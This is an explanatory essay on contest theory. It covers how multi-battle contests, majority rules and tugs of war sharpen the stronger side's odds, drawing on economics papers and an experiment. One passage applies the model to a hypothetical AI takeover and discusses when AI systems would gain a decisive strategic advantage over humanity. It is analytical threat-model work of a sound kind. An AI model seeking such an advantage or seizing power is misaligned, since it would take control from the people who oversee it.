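# Contests made of many battles: how they sharpen the odds of victory, and whether an AI takeover would be one

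## Power, luck and the odds of winning one battle

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies rivalries in which each side spends resources to improve its chance of beating the other. War is the obvious example, but economists use the same mathematics for lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races, lobbying and sport. Much of the theory is about how likely one side is to win if it is, say, twice as strong as the other. Another question is whether those odds change when the contest is decided by a hundred battles instead of one.

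The number of clashes in a war can greatly change the stronger side's odds of winning. A side with a two-in-three chance of winning any clash will lose a one-clash war a third of the time. If victory instead goes to whoever wins most of 101 clashes, and luck in each clash is independent of luck in the others, the same side wins the war more than 99.9% of the time. How much the number of clashes matters in a particular conflict depends partly on how strength and luck combine to decide each one.

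### From strength to a probability

Economists describe a single clash with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into each side's probability of winning. ("Odds" here means that probability, not a bookmaker's ratio.) Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a factory's production function, except that the inputs work against each other instead of together, and the output is a chance of winning instead of a definite quantity. The two sides' chances must add up to one, and a side's chance must rise with its own resources and fall with its opponent's.

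The simplest such formula is the lottery form. If the sides commit resources x and y, the first side wins with probability x/(x+y), its share of the total. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) explain in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* that the name comes from treating each unit of resources as a ticket in a random draw that picks the winner. A side with twice its opponent's resources has a two-thirds chance of winning.

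At least one realistic process produces exactly this rule. Suppose two firms run independent experiments of the same kind, and the firm with the single best result wins a patent. The first firm runs 20 experiments and the second runs 10. Each of the 30 is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability 20/30. Jia and colleagues report a general version of this result for innovation contests.

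In many contests strength counts for more than that, or for less. The ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock made standard in studies of lobbying, allows for this with one extra number, r:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes the same relationship as p/(1−p) = (x/y)^r. The ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their resources raised to the power r, the decisiveness exponent. When r is 1, the formula reduces to the lottery form. As r shrinks towards zero, the contest approaches a coin toss, whatever the sides commit. As r grows without limit, the formula approaches the all-or-nothing form, in which the side committing more always wins. Economists call this limit the auction form, because the highest bidder takes the prize. Hirshleifer notes that the Lanchester equations, a classic model of attrition in combat,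 also take this form, since the larger force (after an adjustment for fighting quality) always wins.

A side with a 2:1 advantage has a 67% chance of winning when r is 1, 80% when r is 2 and 94% when r is 4. The chances for smaller and larger advantages are shown below.

| Power ratio | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
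| 3 to 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The exponent r goes by several names. Hirshleifer calls it the "mass effect parameter", while de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, call it the "technology parameter" in a simulation where neighbours cooperate, cheat or fight. Jia and colleagues call it the "noise" of the contest, although a high value means that luck matters less. They treat each side's performance as its resources multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. When r is high, the random factors vary little, so the stronger side usually wins.

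The patent example also illustrates the exponent r. If doubling a firm's resources quadrupled the number of experiments it could run, a firm with twice its rival's resources would run 40 experiments to the rival's 10 and win 80% of the time, which is the ratio form with r equal to 2. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes r slightly differently, as the number of independent attempts each side makes, with only the best attempt counting. Taken literally, this does not work, because the stronger side still has two chances in three of winning when both sides make the same number of attempts. The exponent rises only if the number of attempts grows faster than resources do.

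The value of r in real wars is poorly known. Jia and Skaperdas found only a small body of work that estimates these functions from battle records, partly because usable data are scarce. The values in the table are illustrations.

Hirshleifer points out that p can mean either the probability of winning the whole prize or the share of it that a side gets. If two companies split a market two to one, both get something, and luck may have played no part. For two armies fighting over a capital city, it is natural to read p as a probability.

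### Ratios and differences

The ratio form has a property that suits some conflicts better than others: only relative strength matters. An army of 2,000 facing 1,000 has the same chance as a patrol of 200 facing 100. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative, the logistic form, in which the chance depends on the difference in strength:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

Here k sets how much each unit of difference counts. With k at 0.02, the patrol of 200 beats the patrol of 100 about 88% of the time. The army of 2,000 facing 1,000 has a lead of 1,000 soldiers, ten times the patrol's, and its chance of losing falls to roughly one in 500 million. An army of 1,100 facing 1,000 has the same chance of winning as the patrol, since both have 100 extra soldiers.

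Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from short lists of assumptions, so neither has the stronger mathematical basis. The choice depends on the conflict. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit an idealised battle, with uniform ground, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He recommends the difference form where the weaker side has refuges, where information is poor, or where the winner tires. A side that commits nothing may still keep something there. The logistic formula allows for that. With k at 0.02, a side with no forces facing 100 still has a 12% chance of winning. Under the ratio form, it would lose to an opponent with any forces at all.

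The choice of form also affects whether anyone fights. Under the ratio form, if neither side arms, either can take the whole prize with the smallest possible force, so mutual disarmament never lasts. Under the logistic form, a tiny force brings only a tiny gain, so either peace or one side's surrender can be stable.

Hirshleifer's other argument for the logistic form is that, in military experience, the big gain comes from going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. On the logistic curve, each additional soldier adds more to the chance of winning than the last until the forces are equal, and less after that. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart 2021) accepts the argument and cites Clausewitz in support. Under the ratio form, the gains start to shrink earlier, at 58% of the enemy's strength when r is 2 and from the first soldier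 when r is 1 or less.

Hirshleifer also cites curves that the military historian T. N. Dupuy drew from fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. These curves generally bend close to equal strength, though slightly off it. This is weaker support than it seems, because the ratio form with r at 4 also bends near equal strength, at 88% of the enemy's, so curves like Dupuy's can't be used to distinguish the two forms.

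Models of conflict over AI have used both the ratio form and the difference form. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, treat the political struggle over whether AI should replace workers as a series of battles, each of which follows the ratio form. Their "randomness parameter" is 1/r. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) applies a logistic function to a race for superintelligence. It uses the leader's capability advantage as the difference and replaces k with a term for technological uncertainty. As that uncertainty approaches zero, the function approaches the all-or-nothing form, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory.

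The two families differ less than the examples suggest. Jia and colleagues point out that the ratio form becomes the logistic form if we measure each side's strength by its logarithm. This conversion also gives a simple way to measure how sharply the odds respond to power.

### Measuring steepness

Let L be the natural logarithm of the power ratio x/y, so that L is zero when the sides are equal. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio form by x^r gives p = 1/(1 + (y/x)^r), which is the same as

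p = 1 / (1 + exp(−rL))

The slope of this curve is r·p·(1−p). At parity, p is one half, so the slope is r/4. A 10% advantage in power makes L about 0.095. Multiplying that by r/4 gives a gain of about 2.4 percentage points when r is 1 and about 9.5 points when r is 4, close to the exact values in the first row of the table.

Steepness here means the slope of the probability of winning, plotted against the logarithm of the power ratio, at the ratio where each side is equally likely to win. The effective exponent of a contest is four times that slope, which is the r a single battle would need to be equally steep at that point.

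The definition is useful because it applies to contests of any internal complexity. Suppose that in a simulation of a whole war, each side has a 50% chance of winning at equal strength, and a side that is 10% stronger has a 60% chance. The slope is about 0.10/0.095, or 1.05, so the effective exponent is a little over 4, even if each battle inside the simulation follows the lottery form.

The exponent r determines how much a side's relative power must change to take it from a 10% chance of winning to a 90% chance. In the ratio form, its power must rise from 1/9^(1/r) times its opponent's to 9^(1/r) times. With r at 1, that is from one ninth of its opponent's power to nine times it. With r at 4, the range is 0.58 to 1.73. With r at 20, it is 0.90 to 1.12, and the curve looks much like a threshold.

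Two sides with equal power need not have equal odds of winning. Defenders often have an advantage, which modellers represent by multiplying one side's term in the formula by a constant. If r is 2 and the defender's term counts four times as much, an attacker needs twice the defender's power for an even chance. This moves the point of even odds, but the slope there is still r/4. An advantage of position is therefore independent of how steep the curve is.

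In the original logistic form, the effective exponent for two equal forces is k times the size of each force. If k is 0.02, the exponent is 2 for forces of 100 and 20 for forces of 1,000, so this form automatically makes bigger battles more decisive.

The measure matches two curves only at their midpoints, so two contests with the same effective exponent may still give a very weak side different chances of winning.

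### Contests made of battles

Many conflicts involve more than one battle. Kovenock and Roberson describe such a contest by three components: the contest success function in each battle, the rule that turns battles won and lost into an overall result, and the budgets or costs that govern how each side spreads its forces.

Contests differ in how many battles a side must win. Under majority rule, a side must win more than half of them. Under a weakest-link rule it must win every battle, and under a best-shot rule it needs to win only one. The last two rules often apply to opposing sides of the same contest, as when a government has to protect every target and a terrorist group needs to hit only one.

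A side may have to divide a fixed stock of forces among several fronts without seeing how its opponent has divided its own. This is the Colonel Blotto game, which *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys. Or a side may invest in something that helps on every front at once, such as a better command centre.

Kovenock and Roberson show that without a link of this kind, each side does best to treat every battle as if the others did not exist. This is the case when a side simply collects the value of each battle it wins, and the effort it puts into one battle doesn't affect how much it can put into the others. They also assume that luck in one battle is independent of luck in the others, but this can easily be false in real conflicts.

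When every battle depends on the same uncertain event, the whole is a single-draw contest, however many battles there are. Suppose two armies fight fifty engagements, all of which depend on whether one side has broken the other's codes. That side wins nearly all fifty if it has and loses nearly all if it hasn't. Its aggregate odds, meaning its probability of winning the whole contest, are then close to the odds that it broke the codes, and the number of engagements adds almost nothing to the steepness.

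The kind of contest an AI takeover would be matters to researchers who study AI risk because it affects how suddenly the danger would rise as AI systems gained power. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position from which one or more AI systems would succeed in taking over if they tried. With an effective exponent of 1, AI systems' chance of success would rise gradually, from 25% at a third of humanity's power to 50% at equal power. With an effective exponent of 20, it would jump from 11% to 87% as their power grew from 90% to 110% of humanity's. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that AI capabilities improve continuously, which is compatible with either case, because smooth growth in power can still cause a rapid rise in the chance of success when the exponent is high.

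## How winning most of many battles sharpens the odds

In the simplest contest with many battles, two sides fight an odd number of battles, n, and whichever side wins most of them wins the contest. Suppose one side wins each battle with probability p, independently of the others. If there are three battles, that side can win the contest by winning all three, which has probability p³, or by winning exactly two. The one loss can come first, second or third, so winning exactly two has probability 3p²(1−p). If p is 2/3, the side's chance of winning the contest is 8/27 + 12/27 = 20/27, or about 74%.

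The same counting works for any odd n. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to pick which k battles the side wins. Each of those ways has probability p^k (1−p)^(n−k), and adding them up for every k that makes a majority gives the aggregate odds:

P = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), with k running from (n+1)/2 to n

The table shows P for a side with a slight advantage in each battle and for one with a large advantage.

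| Number of battles | p = 0.55 | p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 74% |
| 7 | 61% | 83% |
| 21 | 68% | 94% |
| 101 | 84% | 99.97% |

A slight advantage grows slowly. A side with a 55% chance of winning each battle needs about a hundred battles to reach the overall odds that a side with a 2/3 chance reaches in seven. Each extra pair of battles also adds less than the pair before. Two more battles can change the winner only if the leader is ahead by a single victory and then loses both, and such narrow leads become rarer as the number of battles grows. For a side with a 2/3 chance in each battle, going from three battles to five adds about 5 percentage points, while going from 19 to 21 adds less than one.

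This is the mathematics of Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns voters choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, so a correct vote corresponds to a won battle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives two conditions: voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and each must have the same probability of being right, above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as their number grows without limit. *Jury Theorems* regards that last conclusion as untenable for real electorates, mainly because voters share evidence and so share mistakes. Battles may not be independent either, since the same luck can affect several of them.

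### Why the uncertainty shrinks

In a single battle, luck can easily outweigh a small advantage. Over many battles, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the share of battles that a side wins settles close to p. For nearly equal sides, that share typically differs from p by about 1/(2√n) (its standard deviation), which is 11 percentage points for 21 battles, 5 for 101 and half a point for 10,001.

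The odds of winning the contest depend on how this deviation compares with the side's expected margin over one half. A side with p at 0.55 expects to win 55% of the battles, 5 points above half. With 101 battles, 5 points is one standard deviation. A result falls more than one standard deviation below its average about 16% of the time, which is why the table gives this side an 84% chance of winning the contest. With 21 battles, the same 5 points is less than half a standard deviation, so the side loses about a third of the time.

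Because the deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of battles, a side with a tenth of the advantage needs about a hundred times as many battles for the same odds of victory. Figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* fit this closely. A majority of 17 voters is right more than 80% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but reaching that level takes 1,771 voters if each is right only 51% of the time.

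### The effective exponent of a majority contest

To see how sharply the aggregate odds respond to power, suppose a side's chance in every battle rises by a small amount, say a tenth of a percentage point. One battle changes the overall result only if the other n−1 split evenly, which makes that battle pivotal. The aggregate odds therefore rise by a tenth of a point multiplied by n and by the probability that a given battle is pivotal.

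Rivas (2024), in *Contests with a Jury*, reaches the same result by rewriting the binomial sum as an integral, which is easy to differentiate. In symbols, the slope of P with respect to p is

dP/dp = n × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) × [p(1−p)]^((n−1)/2)

Everything after the first n is the pivotal probability. When the sides are equal, it is 1/2 for three battles, 3/8 for five and about 8% for 101. This probability falls as n rises, but more slowly than n grows, so the product of n and the probability keeps rising.

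The rest follows from the ratio form. At parity, p itself rises with the logarithm of the power ratio at a rate of r/4. Multiplying this by dP/dp gives the slope of the aggregate odds, and the effective exponent is four times that slope:

effective exponent = r × n × (pivotal probability at parity) ≈ r√(2n/π)

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials and is within 4% at seven battles. The table below gives exact values for battles that follow the lottery form (r = 1). Its last column shows how much more powerful a side must be than its opponent, in every battle, to have a 90% chance of winning the majority.

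| Number of battles | Pivotal probability | Effective exponent | Power ratio for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 38% | 1.88 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 31% | 2.19 | 2.6 |
| 21 | 18% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 101 | 8% | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,001 | 2.5% | 25 | 1.08 |

A side 10% stronger than its opponent wins a single lottery battle 52% of the time and a majority of 101 such battles 68% of the time. The number of battles needed to reach a given effective exponent is about 1.57 times the square of the ratio of that exponent to r. An effective exponent of 20 takes roughly 630 lottery battles, but only about 40 if each battle is already fairly decisive, with an r of 4.

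Adding battles does not change the power ratio at which both sides are equally likely to win. An attacker who needs twice the defender's power for an even chance of winning one battle needs the same advantage for an even chance of winning most of 101 battles.

When the sides are far from equal in power, the effective exponent understates the weaker side's disadvantage. A side with a third of its opponent's power has a one-in-four chance of winning a lottery battle. It would win a single battle with an exponent of 8.0 about once in 7,000 tries. Its chance of winning most of 101 lottery battles, where the effective exponent is also 8.0, is about one in 30 million. A very weak side has to win at least 51 separate battles, and doubling its power nearly doubles its chance in each.

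The odds sharpen partly because the side that wins most of the battles takes the whole prize. If the sides divided the prize in proportion to the battles each had won, a side with a 55% chance of winning each battle would expect 55% of the prize, whether there were three battles or a thousand. Extra battles would make its share more predictable but no larger on average.

The other is that the power ratio stays the same in every battle. Under the ratio form, splitting the armies doesn't change this, because two armies that each split into 101 equal parts have the same relative strength in each battle as they had when whole. Under the logistic form, which depends on the difference in numbers, more battles sharpen the odds if the full armies can fight in each one, but blunt them if the armies must be divided among the battles. For example, if two armies of about 1,000 soldiers fight a single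 battle with k at 0.02, the effective exponent is 20. If they split evenly among 101 battles, with about ten soldiers from each side in each one, the exponent in each battle drops to 0.2 and the effective exponent of the whole war is only 1.6. If the full armies could fight all 101 battles at full strength, it would be about 160.

### What happens when effort is costly

The calculations above take each side's power as fixed. But in an election campaign or a lawsuit, the sides choose how much to spend, and the steepness of the contest affects their choice.

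In *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, Snyder (1989) found that parties trying to win as many legislative seats as possible on average may spend in qualitatively different ways from parties trying to maximise their chance of a majority. One more seat always adds to a party's total, but it changes who holds the majority only when the other seats split evenly.

Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, analysed two equally matched candidates who campaign in n districts at the same time, each trying to win most of them. The prize is worth 1, and neither candidate gets back the money they spend. Each district follows the ratio form, with r no greater than 1. Because spending in each district has diminishing returns, each candidate does best to spend the same amount in every district.

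The question is whether the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a definite amount for each candidate to spend such that neither could do better by changing their own amount. If there is one, the last dollar that a candidate spends in a district must bring in exactly one dollar's worth of extra chance at the prize. When both candidates spend x in a district, a little more spending raises the chance of winning it at a rate of r/(4x). Winning it matters only if the district is pivotal. Setting r/(4x) times the pivotal probability equal to 1 gives

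x = r × (pivotal probability) / 4

Across the n districts, each candidate spends n times this amount, which is a quarter of the effective exponent. Each wins half the time, so the average payoff is one half minus a quarter of the effective exponent.

With lottery battles, a candidate's payoff is 0.25 when there is one battle, 0.125 when there are three and 0.031 when there are five. With seven it would be −0.047, so the candidate would do better to spend nothing and lose. A pure-strategy equilibrium therefore exists for up to five lottery battles but not for seven or more.

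The payoff reaches zero when the effective exponent is 2, which happens between five battles (1.88) and seven (2.19). The same limit applies to a single battle between equal sides, where each side spends r/4 and expects a payoff of 1/2 − r/4, which is negative once r exceeds 2. In this respect, seven lottery battles are like one battle with r at 2.19. Kovenock and Roberson draw the same parallel, explaining that adding battles reduces the noise in the overall contest, much as a higher r does in a single battle.

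Sources seem to differ on how much of the result is Snyder's. Kovenock and Roberson credit Snyder with showing that the equilibrium exists for up to five battles, and Klumpp and Polborn with showing that it doesn't for seven or more. According to Rivas, Snyder's condition was narrower, requiring r times n to be at most 1, which lottery battles satisfy only when there is one battle. Klumpp and Polborn give the exact cut-off for equal sides.

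The cut-off comes later when battles are noisier. Setting r√(2n/π) equal to 2 gives about 2π/r² battles, so halving r roughly quadruples the number. Klumpp and Polborn's exact condition allows 23 battles when r is 0.5. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) tabulates the limit as the largest r that equal sides can have for a given number of battles: 0.91 for seven battles, 0.54 for 21 and 0.35 for 51.

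Beyond the cut-off, each candidate has to choose spending at random, as in an auction where every bidder pays. Klumpp and Polborn explain why no fixed amount is stable when n is large. If both candidates spent the same, either could add a little in every district, gain a slight advantage in each and win the majority almost every time. The other would respond in the same way. In the random equilibrium, each spends half the value of the prize on average and expects to gain nothing. (Fighting the same battles in sequence leaves them with something, because an early lead discourages the loser from spending.)

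Equally matched sides thus have the same odds however many battles there are, but they spend more when there are more battles, up to a limit. Together they spend half the prize's value when there is one lottery battle, 94% when there are five, and on average all of it when there are seven or more.

### Unequal sides

The cut-off between five and seven applies only to equal sides. When one side has lower costs, Fan and colleagues find that a pure-strategy equilibrium is guaranteed for every cost difference only if r is at most 2/(n+1). That limit is 0.5 for three battles and about 0.09 for 21.

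This limit is tighter because the weaker side may prefer to give up. When its effort is very small, its chance in each battle is roughly proportional to that effort raised to the power r. It needs (n+1)/2 victories, so its chance of winning a majority is roughly proportional to effort raised to the power r(n+1)/2. If that power is greater than 1, the first bit of effort is nearly worthless. With three lottery battles the power is 2, so halving a small effort cuts the chance of winning to a quarter of what it was but saves only half the effort. Once the weaker side gives up, the stronger side has no reason to keep putting in as much effort. Rivas's conditions imply that, with three lottery battles, the equilibrium disappears once one side's costs are more than about 1.55 times the other's.

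Rivas also finds that, with unequal sides, adding battles can eventually reduce effort. He models contestants who each make a single effort, such as a grant application, which a panel of jurors judges by majority vote. In one example, r is 0.5 and effort is a fifth as burdensome for one contestant as for the other. The stronger contestant wins each juror's vote about 69% of the time, and total effort is highest with five jurors. With a larger panel, the jurors split evenly so rarely that extra effort seldom changes the verdict. Fan and colleagues find that, as long as r is within their limit and n is odd, majority rule draws the most effort from equal sides. If the sides are unequal enough, the organiser can draw more effort by requiring a wider margin of victory and splitting the prize when neither side achieves it.

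It is unclear how far these results carry over to war, because they assume that both sides know each other's costs and value the prize equally, and most also assume diminishing returns to effort in each battle. The sharpening of the odds depends only on luck being independent from battle to battle and on victory going to whoever wins most of the battles, so it does not need these assumptions.

### The limits of sharpening

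For any finite number of battles, the odds of winning most of them remain a smooth function of power. Even with 1,001 lottery battles, a side needs 8% more power than its opponent to have a 90% chance of winning. The curve takes the all-or-nothing form only in the limit of infinitely many battles.

A side with even odds in each battle gains nothing from fighting more of them. Every sequence of results in which it wins the majority has an equally likely mirror image, with each victory and defeat swapped, so its chance of winning the war stays at 50% for any odd number of battles. Extra battles hurt a side with less than even odds. A side with a 45% chance of winning each battle has a 45% chance of winning a war of one battle and a 16% chance of winning a war of 101.

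## Battles fought in sequence: leads, momentum and tugs of war

A war may go on until one side is so far ahead that the other gives up, so the number of battles isn't fixed in advance. The tug of war is a simple model of this, in which the first side to lead by L battles wins. If L is 5, a side can win by 5 battles to 0 or by 30 to 25.

The odds of winning come from an old problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, in which two gamblers start with L coins each and bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. Suppose side A wins each battle with probability p and side B with probability q = 1 − p, independently of earlier results. If A wins the war after losing k battles, it must have won k + L, and any particular sequence of that kind has probability p^(k+L) q^k. Swapping the winner of every battle gives a sequence in which B wins the war, with probability q^(k+L) p^k. A's sequence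 is (p/q)^L times as likely as B's, whatever k is. Every sequence that A wins has a mirror image like this, so A's total chance is (p/q)^L times B's. The probability that the war goes on forever is zero, so the two chances add up to one, and A's is

P = p^L / (p^L + q^L)

If each battle follows the ratio form, p/q equals (x/y)^r, so P/(1−P) equals (x/y)^(rL). The tug of war as a whole therefore also follows the ratio form, with an exponent of rL instead of r. This exponent is exact at every power ratio, whereas the effective exponent of a majority contest describes the curve only near even odds.

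The table shows the results for lottery battles, where the effective exponent is simply L.

| Lead needed (L) | Chance of victory at 2:1 | Average battles at 2:1 | Average battles between equals | Power ratio for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 89% | 7 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 97% | 14 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 30 | 100 | 1.2 |

With a 2:1 advantage, the stronger side wins two battles in three, so its lead grows by an average of a third of a battle per battle fought. When L is 5, that side finishes five ahead in 32 wars out of 33 and five behind in the other, so its average final lead is 4.7. Dividing 4.7 by a third gives an average war length of about 14 battles.

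Between equal sides, a tug of war won by a lead of L battles takes L² battles on average, or 25 when L is 5. A majority of 25 lottery battles has an effective exponent of 4.0, compared with 5 for this tug of war. The tug of war sharpens the odds more because it stops early when the results are lopsided and continues when they are close.

Between equals, a side that is d battles ahead wins the war with probability (L+d)/(2L). When L is 5, a lead of one gives it a 60% chance and a lead of four gives it 90%. A lead is much less safe against a stronger opponent. A side with twice its enemy's power still has an even chance of winning when it is four battles behind and one defeat from losing the war.

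### Spreading fixed forces over a series

These results depend on p staying the same throughout the war, but p may change if the sides fight harder in some battles than in others. In a short campaign, an army may have to fight with only the forces it starts with, and any left unused at the end are worthless to it. Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, analysed a best-of-N series under these conditions. Before each battle, both sides know the score and what forces the other has left.

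In the only equilibrium, each side spends 1/N of its budget on every battle, whether it is ahead or behind. The odds therefore stay the same from battle to battle, and the majority formula gives the right odds for the whole series. Solomon found the same equilibrium independently, and the three published a joint article on it in 2019.

Later battles can be more decisive, which is a reason to save forces for them, but they may never take place, which is a reason to use forces early. These two effects cancel exactly. In a best-of-three series between equals, a side has a 75% chance of winning the series if it wins the first battle and a 25% chance if it loses, a difference of 50 percentage points. Winning the third battle instead of losing it makes a difference of 100 points, but that battle is fought only half the time, so forces saved for it are worth the same on average. The balance still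 holds after the first battle. The leader's chance of winning the series is 100% if it wins the second battle and 50% if it loses, again a difference of 50 points, and there is still only a 50% chance of a third battle.

The result covers any odd number of battles and many contest success functions, including the ratio form with r up to 1. But more battles do not always favour the stronger side. Klumpp and Konrad give an example in which p is (x+1)/(x+y+2), as if each side had one free unit of force in every battle. With budgets of 3 and 1, the stronger side wins a single battle 67% of the time, but its chance of winning a long series falls towards 50%. As the sides spread their budgets more thinly, the free units largely determine the odds of each battle, and the stronger side's advantage in each battle shrinks faster than luck averages out. With budgets of 20 and 5, its chance of winning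 rises from 78% for one battle to 87% for 11, then declines as more battles are added.

Both sides may also choose how large a force to raise before the series begins. In a series of up to five lottery battles, each side raises the same amount it would spend if all the battles were simultaneous. A long enough series again resembles a single all-or-nothing contest. Klumpp and Konrad show that each side then does nearly as well as it can by picking its budget at random, with every amount from zero to the full value of the prize equally likely.

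A tug of war has no fixed number of battles, so a side can't divide its budget evenly among them. Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, found an equilibrium in which both sides spend the same percentage of their remaining budgets as each other in every battle, with the percentage depending on the score. The ratio of their budgets therefore never changes, so p stays constant and the gambler's-ruin formula holds. With L at 6 and equal budgets, each side spends 2.8% of what it has left when the score is level and 9.1% when either side is one victory from winning.

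This equilibrium exists only when r is 1/2 or less. Klumpp derived the percentages algebraically but had to check by computer that neither side could do better by departing from them. When r is 1, a poorer side that is close to victory can gain by departing from them. Suppose L is 6 and a side with a fifth of its opponent's budget is five battles ahead. If both sides follow the rule, each spends two thirds of its forces on the next battle, and the poorer side has a 20% chance of winning the war. If the poorer side instead spends nothing on that battle, its lead drops to four, but it then has three fifths of its opponent's remaining forces and a 36% chance of winning the war.

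When r is 1/2, luck counts for a lot in each battle, so the odds sharpen more slowly. If the required lead is five, a side with a 2:1 advantage has an 85% chance of victory instead of 97%. A required lead of ten raises the chance to 97%, but the contest then lasts about 55 battles on average.

### Costly effort and the weight of the first battle

Governments and candidates can often raise more resources as they go, and can stop when the prize no longer seems worth the effort. An early lead then affects how hard each side fights. Klumpp credits Harris and Vickers (1987) with the first game-theoretic model of a tug of war. In their model, the leader spends more and is more likely to win the next battle, and the other side spends less the further it falls behind.

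Klumpp and Polborn work backward through a best-of-three race with lottery battles and a prize worth 1. If the score is level after two battles, each candidate spends 1/4 on the third and wins half the time, so reaching that battle is worth 1/4 to each. In the second battle, the leader therefore has 3/4 at stake, because winning brings 1 and losing still leaves 1/4. The other candidate has only 1/4 at stake, since losing ends the race. Spending is proportional to the stakes, so the leader outspends the other three to one and wins the second battle 75% of the time. The winner of the first battle therefore wins the race 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% if every battle were a coin toss.

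The stakes differ only because the third battle is costly. Winning the second battle raises either candidate's chance of winning the race by 50 percentage points. But the leader avoids spending 1/4 on a third battle by winning the second, whereas the other candidate has to spend 1/4 on a third battle after winning the second.

In a race of 99 districts between equal candidates, the winner of the first district wins the race 90.5% of the time. If every district stayed an even contest, the figure would be 54%. Luck in the first district therefore decides most races, and the other 98 districts do little to average it out. The effect is weaker when battles are noisier. With r at 1/2, the winner of the first district wins 75% of races.

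Effort can be even more concentrated when each battle follows the all-or-nothing form. According to Klumpp, the sides in a tug of war that Konrad and Kovenock analysed in 2005 make an effort at only one or two of the possible scores. Konrad and Kovenock's 2009 model of best-of series has a similar pattern, unless winning an individual battle also earns a prize.

However, momentum does not necessarily make strength count for less. Klumpp and Polborn also calculated that in a race of 19 districts, a candidate who gets 20% more out of each dollar wins 97% of the time when both candidates know about the advantage. If both spent equally in every district, the stronger candidate would win each district 54.5% of the time and the race about 66% of the time. For a 20% advantage to give a 97% chance of winning a single battle, the exponent would have to be about 19, while a majority of 19 lottery battles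 has an effective exponent of 3.5.

The odds are so steep because the weaker candidate barely competes. In the first district, the stronger candidate spends about 5% of the prize's value and the weaker one 0.6%, so the stronger wins it 91% of the time. If the weaker candidate wins that district anyway, both spend much more on the second.

This depends on both sides knowing who is stronger. Klumpp and Polborn suggest that if the candidates don't know, a few lucky victories could convince both that the weaker candidate is the better one, and momentum could then carry that candidate to the nomination. They did not work this case out in full, but it seems closer to war, where the sides may disagree about their relative strength until they fight. Momentum is therefore most likely to undo the averaging when the sides are nearly equal or unsure which of them is stronger.

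### Do people give up when they fall behind?

Mago and Sheremeta (2017), in *New Hampshire Effect*, tested these predictions on 144 students at Chapman University. Pairs of students competed for 100 tokens in three lottery battles, and whoever won two took the prize. Half of the students chose their spending for all three battles at once. The others chose it one battle at a time, after seeing the result of the previous battle. Everyone played 20 rounds against randomly changing opponents and paid what they had spent whether they won or lost.

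In theory, each student should spend 37.5 tokens when the battles are simultaneous and only 32 when they are in sequence, because students who lose early battles then try less hard. Students actually spent 40.3 tokens in the simultaneous version, close to the prediction, but 56 in the sequential version, where they lost an average of 6 tokens per round.

There was momentum, as the winner of the first battle won the contest 83% of the time, below the predicted 87.5% but clearly above the 75% expected if each battle were a coin toss. However, the losers of the first battle did not reduce their effort. They spent 19.1 tokens on the first battle and 19.7 on the second, where the prediction was 4.7. Winners spent 25.1 and then 27.0.

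These figures alone don't show that the lead caused the gap in spending, since students who always spend heavily would tend to win the first battle and also outspend their opponents in the second. Mago and Sheremeta ran another version with 60 students, in which a computer picked the winner of the first battle at random and nobody spent tokens on it. The leaders then spent 22.1 tokens on the second battle and their opponents spent 15.2. A lead therefore seems to create a gap in effort by itself, but the ratio was about 1.5 to 1 rather than the predicted 3 to 1.

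Both groups spent less on the second battle in this version than in the original. Mago and Sheremeta take this as evidence that students in the original were partly trying to win back what they had already spent. They also suggest that people enjoy winning for its own sake. If real opponents behave like these students, more of the averaging across battles remains than theory predicts, though contests for a few dollars are weak evidence about war.

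### Rules that let a lead disappear

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, proved that two equal sides in a tug of war together spend less than a fixed fraction of the prize's value, however large the lead needed to win. Once one side is far enough ahead, it is almost certain to win, even if it still needs many more victories, because the other side has almost stopped trying. Klumpp and Polborn's calculations for best-of series fit this pattern, with total spending in lottery battles at about 63% of the prize whether there are 19 districts or 99.

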